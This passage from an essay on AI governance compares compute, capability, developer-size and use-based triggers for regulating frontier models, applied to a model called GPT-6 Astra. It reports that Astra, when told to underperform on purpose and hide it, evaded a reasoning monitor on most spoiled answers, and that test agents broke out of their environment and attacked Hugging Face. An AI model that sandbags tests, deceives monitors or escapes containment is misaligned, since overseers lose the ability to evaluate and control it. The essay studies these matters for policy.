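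Independent evidence is better still, but evidence called "independent" can be produced under very different arrangements. MINT Research reports that METR's team took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face incident. The investigators agreed in advance to answer seven questions, and OpenAI had the right to remove material from the report, though they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR information, includes a similar statement.

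METR could not say the same about its November assessment of Anthropic, which the company heavily redacted. In each case, a company with a large financial interest in the result decided what the public could read. A company that wants to protect its secrets could at least let a government official with no stake in its success read the full version and confirm that the missing pages do not change the conclusion.

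## Rules that do not depend on AGI

Lawmakers can write rules without settling what AGI is or whose motives to trust. They can base duties on something easier to check: the computing power used to train a model, the dangerous things the model can do, the size or conduct of its developer, or what the model is used for. Laws, bills and company policies already use all four criteria, and GPT-6 Astra had met several of them before Brockman announced the AGI era.

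### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

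California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 with a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate the computing involved:

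training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 comes from the roughly six operations per parameter that training takes for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and 38% of California's.

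A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so it knows in advance which duties it will have. No other trigger gives as much warning. But the threshold becomes a poorer guide to ability as training methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. If a model takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today, an equally capable one would take 5 × 10^24 in three years, which is half the EU threshold.

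OpenAI's GPT-5 is more capable than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but it used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue that trend. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more compute again. That looks right, since Brockman said Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*.

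The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 do not count computing done when a model is used. Customers can choose how long Astra reasons before it answers. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 43 on a combined index of tests at the lowest setting and 57 at the highest, with the same training. A company can also run many copies of a model at once, and that computing does not count either.

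Officials could respond by adjusting the threshold. The European Commission can change its own as methods improve. The Frontier Act, a bill in the US Congress, also starts at 10^26 operations, but it would let officials only raise that figure. They could exempt developers whose models had become ordinary, but they could not lower the threshold to cover small models that became dangerous.

### Dangerous capabilities

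The leading companies have written a more direct trigger into their own safety policies. They name a dangerous ability in advance, test each new model for it, and promise stronger safeguards if they find it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 and has two main levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

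On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and it decided to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities at first.

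OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's security experts told Astra to attack a widely used browser and gave it no hints. Up to 64 copies worked on the problem and had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their test version of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.

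An outside firm, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never broke into a fully hardened target. Competent assessors could therefore have disagreed about whether Astra was Critical. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, although it could have cited Irregular's results to support the milder one.

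Rules triggered by a model's capabilities fail if tests miss those capabilities. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because a user might get more out of the model than the testers did. A model might also hide what it can do. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had spoiled, but nearly all of Sol's. If Astra did this without being told to, OpenAI concluded, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because the researchers had ordered the deception, the result doesn't show that Astra deceives testers without such instructions.

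Good tests also become less useful as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were getting top marks on most of its tests of autonomy. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace junior researchers, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

#### Anthropic's research threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the company's own progress and applies when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company came to announce that it had met this threshold. In an earlier version of its share prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold,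 though the company was uncertain. The next day, it said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But they show how much discretion a company has when it applies its own rule. Anthropic had also revised the threshold a few months earlier, according to the list of policy changes in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

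In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If so, the announcement came almost four months late. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a margin of error extending well above and below two, so even an honest assessor with full access could not have determined when the models crossed the threshold.

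It is also unclear what the announcement obliges Anthropic to do. In the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic describes some measures that it cannot commit to on its own, and calls the targets in its safety roadmaps public goals rather than "hard commitments". Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this version dropped earlier promises to slow down or stop unilaterally. Anthropic did postpone its next training run, but Amodei described the delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard of safety, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

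A law could set the thresholds and the consequences, but applying it would still require tests. When OpenAI proposed a federal framework of evaluations and audits, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the framework's most important requirements relied on methods nobody had yet developed.

### The developer's size and conduct

Two American bills introduced on 23 July 2026 combine measures of size and conduct. The larger bill, the Frontier Act, is sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer, each with the duties of the tiers below it.

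| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for an annual independent audit |
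| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Give a licensed verification organisation continuing access to check whether its safety measures are good enough |

A company's size is easy to check from its accounts, and basing rules on size keeps the heaviest duties away from firms that could not afford them. OpenAI would be in the top tier, since Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research computing alone in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. But a company's spending is no better a guide to danger than the computing behind its models, since a thief who copied Astra would have spent nothing on developing it.

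Under the bill's strongest power, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", whether or not it counts as AGI. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only if the secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

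The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. This definition is far more concrete than "disempower humanity". The bill is much vaguer about "imminent", which it defines only as "present or impending". Lawyers could dispute whether a model that can break into hardened browsers presents an impending risk or merely a possible one.

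The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable critical safety incident do not require harm. It interprets one of these, loss of control, as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face even if its agents had damaged nothing.

In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on frontier developers, which would displace much of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A June draft, the Great American AI Act, limited its override of state laws on model development to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Frontier Act's summary includes no such limit.

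The second bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), comes from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. It covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to shut their systems down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after a "covered incident", such as:

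- a system's interference with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its concealment of an ability or action from a monitor
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage.

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

The July break-in exposes a gap in this bill. Its definition of an incident leaves out anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could answer that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The draft is dated 13 July and may not have been written with the incident in mind. Adding a sentence that ends the exemption as soon as a system affects outsiders would close the gap.

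Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the Frontier Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and the Kill Switch Act also went to committee. Both lapse on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, sees signs that kill switches could win large majorities in both parties there. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and Wiblin doubts that stronger rules would get that many votes.

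The government can sometimes restrict AI models without a new law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Export controls let the department act quickly, but Congress did not write them as a safety test for AI models, and they give developers little idea of how to avoid a block. The Frontier Act would let federal officials restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own suspension orders.

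### Use

The oldest approach, which Milton Mueller recommends, regulates the task a system performs, regardless of how intelligent the system is. In the United States, for example, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration to sell software that detects tumours on scans, whether the software is a simple program or an AGI.

The EU's AI Act applies this idea across many sectors. Since February 2025, it has banned a few uses, such as social scoring. It classes others as high-risk, including AI that ranks job applicants, marks exams, assesses creditworthiness, decides who gets public benefits or helps to run a power grid. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These rules would cover software like the Dutch tax authority's.

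EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone these high-risk rules, as the Commission had proposed. The rules for the uses listed above now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028.

A general-purpose model is hard to place in this system because it has no single use. OpenAI does not sell Astra as a recruitment tool, but an employer can ask it to sort job applications. Under the Act, a business that gives a general system a high-risk purpose counts as the system's provider and has all of a provider's duties. A small firm could take on those duties unknowingly by typing a request.

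Rules on how AI is used also do not cover models that are still in testing, as OpenAI's agents were in July. They also do not apply when a company uses a model to build its successor, because that use falls outside the listed sectors. The resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would fill some of these gaps.

### The triggers applied to GPT-6 Astra

The next table applies each trigger to Astra, treating the two American bills as if they had been in force.

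| Trigger | Whether and when Astra met it | Whose evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 operations | Yes, during training; date not public | OpenAI's records; outsiders can only estimate | Notice to the Commission (not public), testing, incident reports |
| SB 53, 10^26 operations | Almost certainly, during training; date not public | OpenAI's records; outsiders can only estimate | Public report by the release on 3 September |
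| OpenAI's Critical level, cybersecurity | Not ruled out on 6 August; confirmed on 1 September | OpenAI's tests and experts, plus outside tests | Paused work, delayed release, stronger safeguards, limited access |
| OpenAI's High level, biology and chemistry | Yes, announced on 3 September | OpenAI's tests, three of four above the guideline, plus outside tests | Refusals, monitoring, account bans |
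| OpenAI's High level, AI self-improvement | No | OpenAI's tests | None |
| Frontier Act, developer's size | Yes, probably before Astra existed | Company accounts and training records | Annual audit, licensed verifier |
| Frontier Act, imminent catastrophic risk | Unknown, because no official had to decide | The commerce secretary's finding | Suspension for up to 45 or 90 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, covered incident | None public at release | The homeland security secretary's finding | An order to restrict the model or shut it down |
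| EU high-risk use | Only if somebody gives it a listed job, from 2 December 2027 | The provider's own classification | Risk management, records, human oversight |

The compute entries are based on an estimate because OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size. Its training would have passed 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about 29 days, according to the rough calculation used earlier.

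None of these entries required anyone to decide whether Astra was AGI, but in every case where Astra met a condition, the decisive evidence came from OpenAI. The company's own policy was also the only one publicly known to have delayed anything. The two laws in force required tests and documents, but there is no public sign that either delayed the release. To get the same delay from a less cautious company, a government would need both a legal threshold and its own access to the evidence, which is one argument for embedded evaluators.

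### Dangers that no single trigger covers

People who worry about AGI can object that its danger comes from general ability, which a list of specific dangers may miss. Suppose a hidden operation inside an AI company requires four skills, and a safety policy flags any model that scores at least 80% on a test of any one of them. A model that scores 70% on all four would not be flagged. If those scores are also its chances of success at each step, it would complete the whole operation 24% of the time, and would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

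Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing whole operations as well as separate skills. OpenAI's second condition for the Critical level, an attack planned and carried out from beginning to end, is such a test. Compute thresholds also help because they cover large models whatever they are good at.

Other effects of general ability fall outside all these rules. If a system did most office work more cheaply than people, millions could lose their jobs even if it never helped anyone build a weapon, hid anything from a monitor or ranked applicants. The system might meet the compute thresholds, but the duties they trigger concern accidents, misuse and loss of control. A government that wants to prepare for mass unemployment would need a different trigger, such as a fall in employment in the occupations most exposed to AI.

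### AGI under other names

Critics of AGI make the opposite objection, that these triggers reintroduce the idea of AGI without using the term. There is some evidence for this. The EU's AI Act measures "high-impact capabilities" against the most advanced models of the day, and its recitals mention models that copy themselves or train other models. Both American bills cover loss of control, and Anthropic's research threshold measures recursive self-improvement. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes catastrophic risk bills as one of the only kinds of AI legislation to advance in 2026, which will concern anyone who thinks such fears draw attention away from present harms.

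But people can find the same rule useful for different reasons. Someone who thinks AGI is a myth can still want to know whether a product on sale can break into a hardened browser, because criminals could soon use it. The evidence for the Critical rating was a working attack, which people could check without a theory of intelligence.

The objection is much stronger against Anthropic's threshold, which the company declared it had met because of what it expected from future models. Triggers of this kind were supposed to replace arguments about the future with observations of the present. Relying on a forecast may be sensible for an early warning, which has to come before the event to be useful. But a sceptic who rejects the forecast has no reason to accept the trigger, and a legislator who copied it into law would again have to ask when AGI will arrive.
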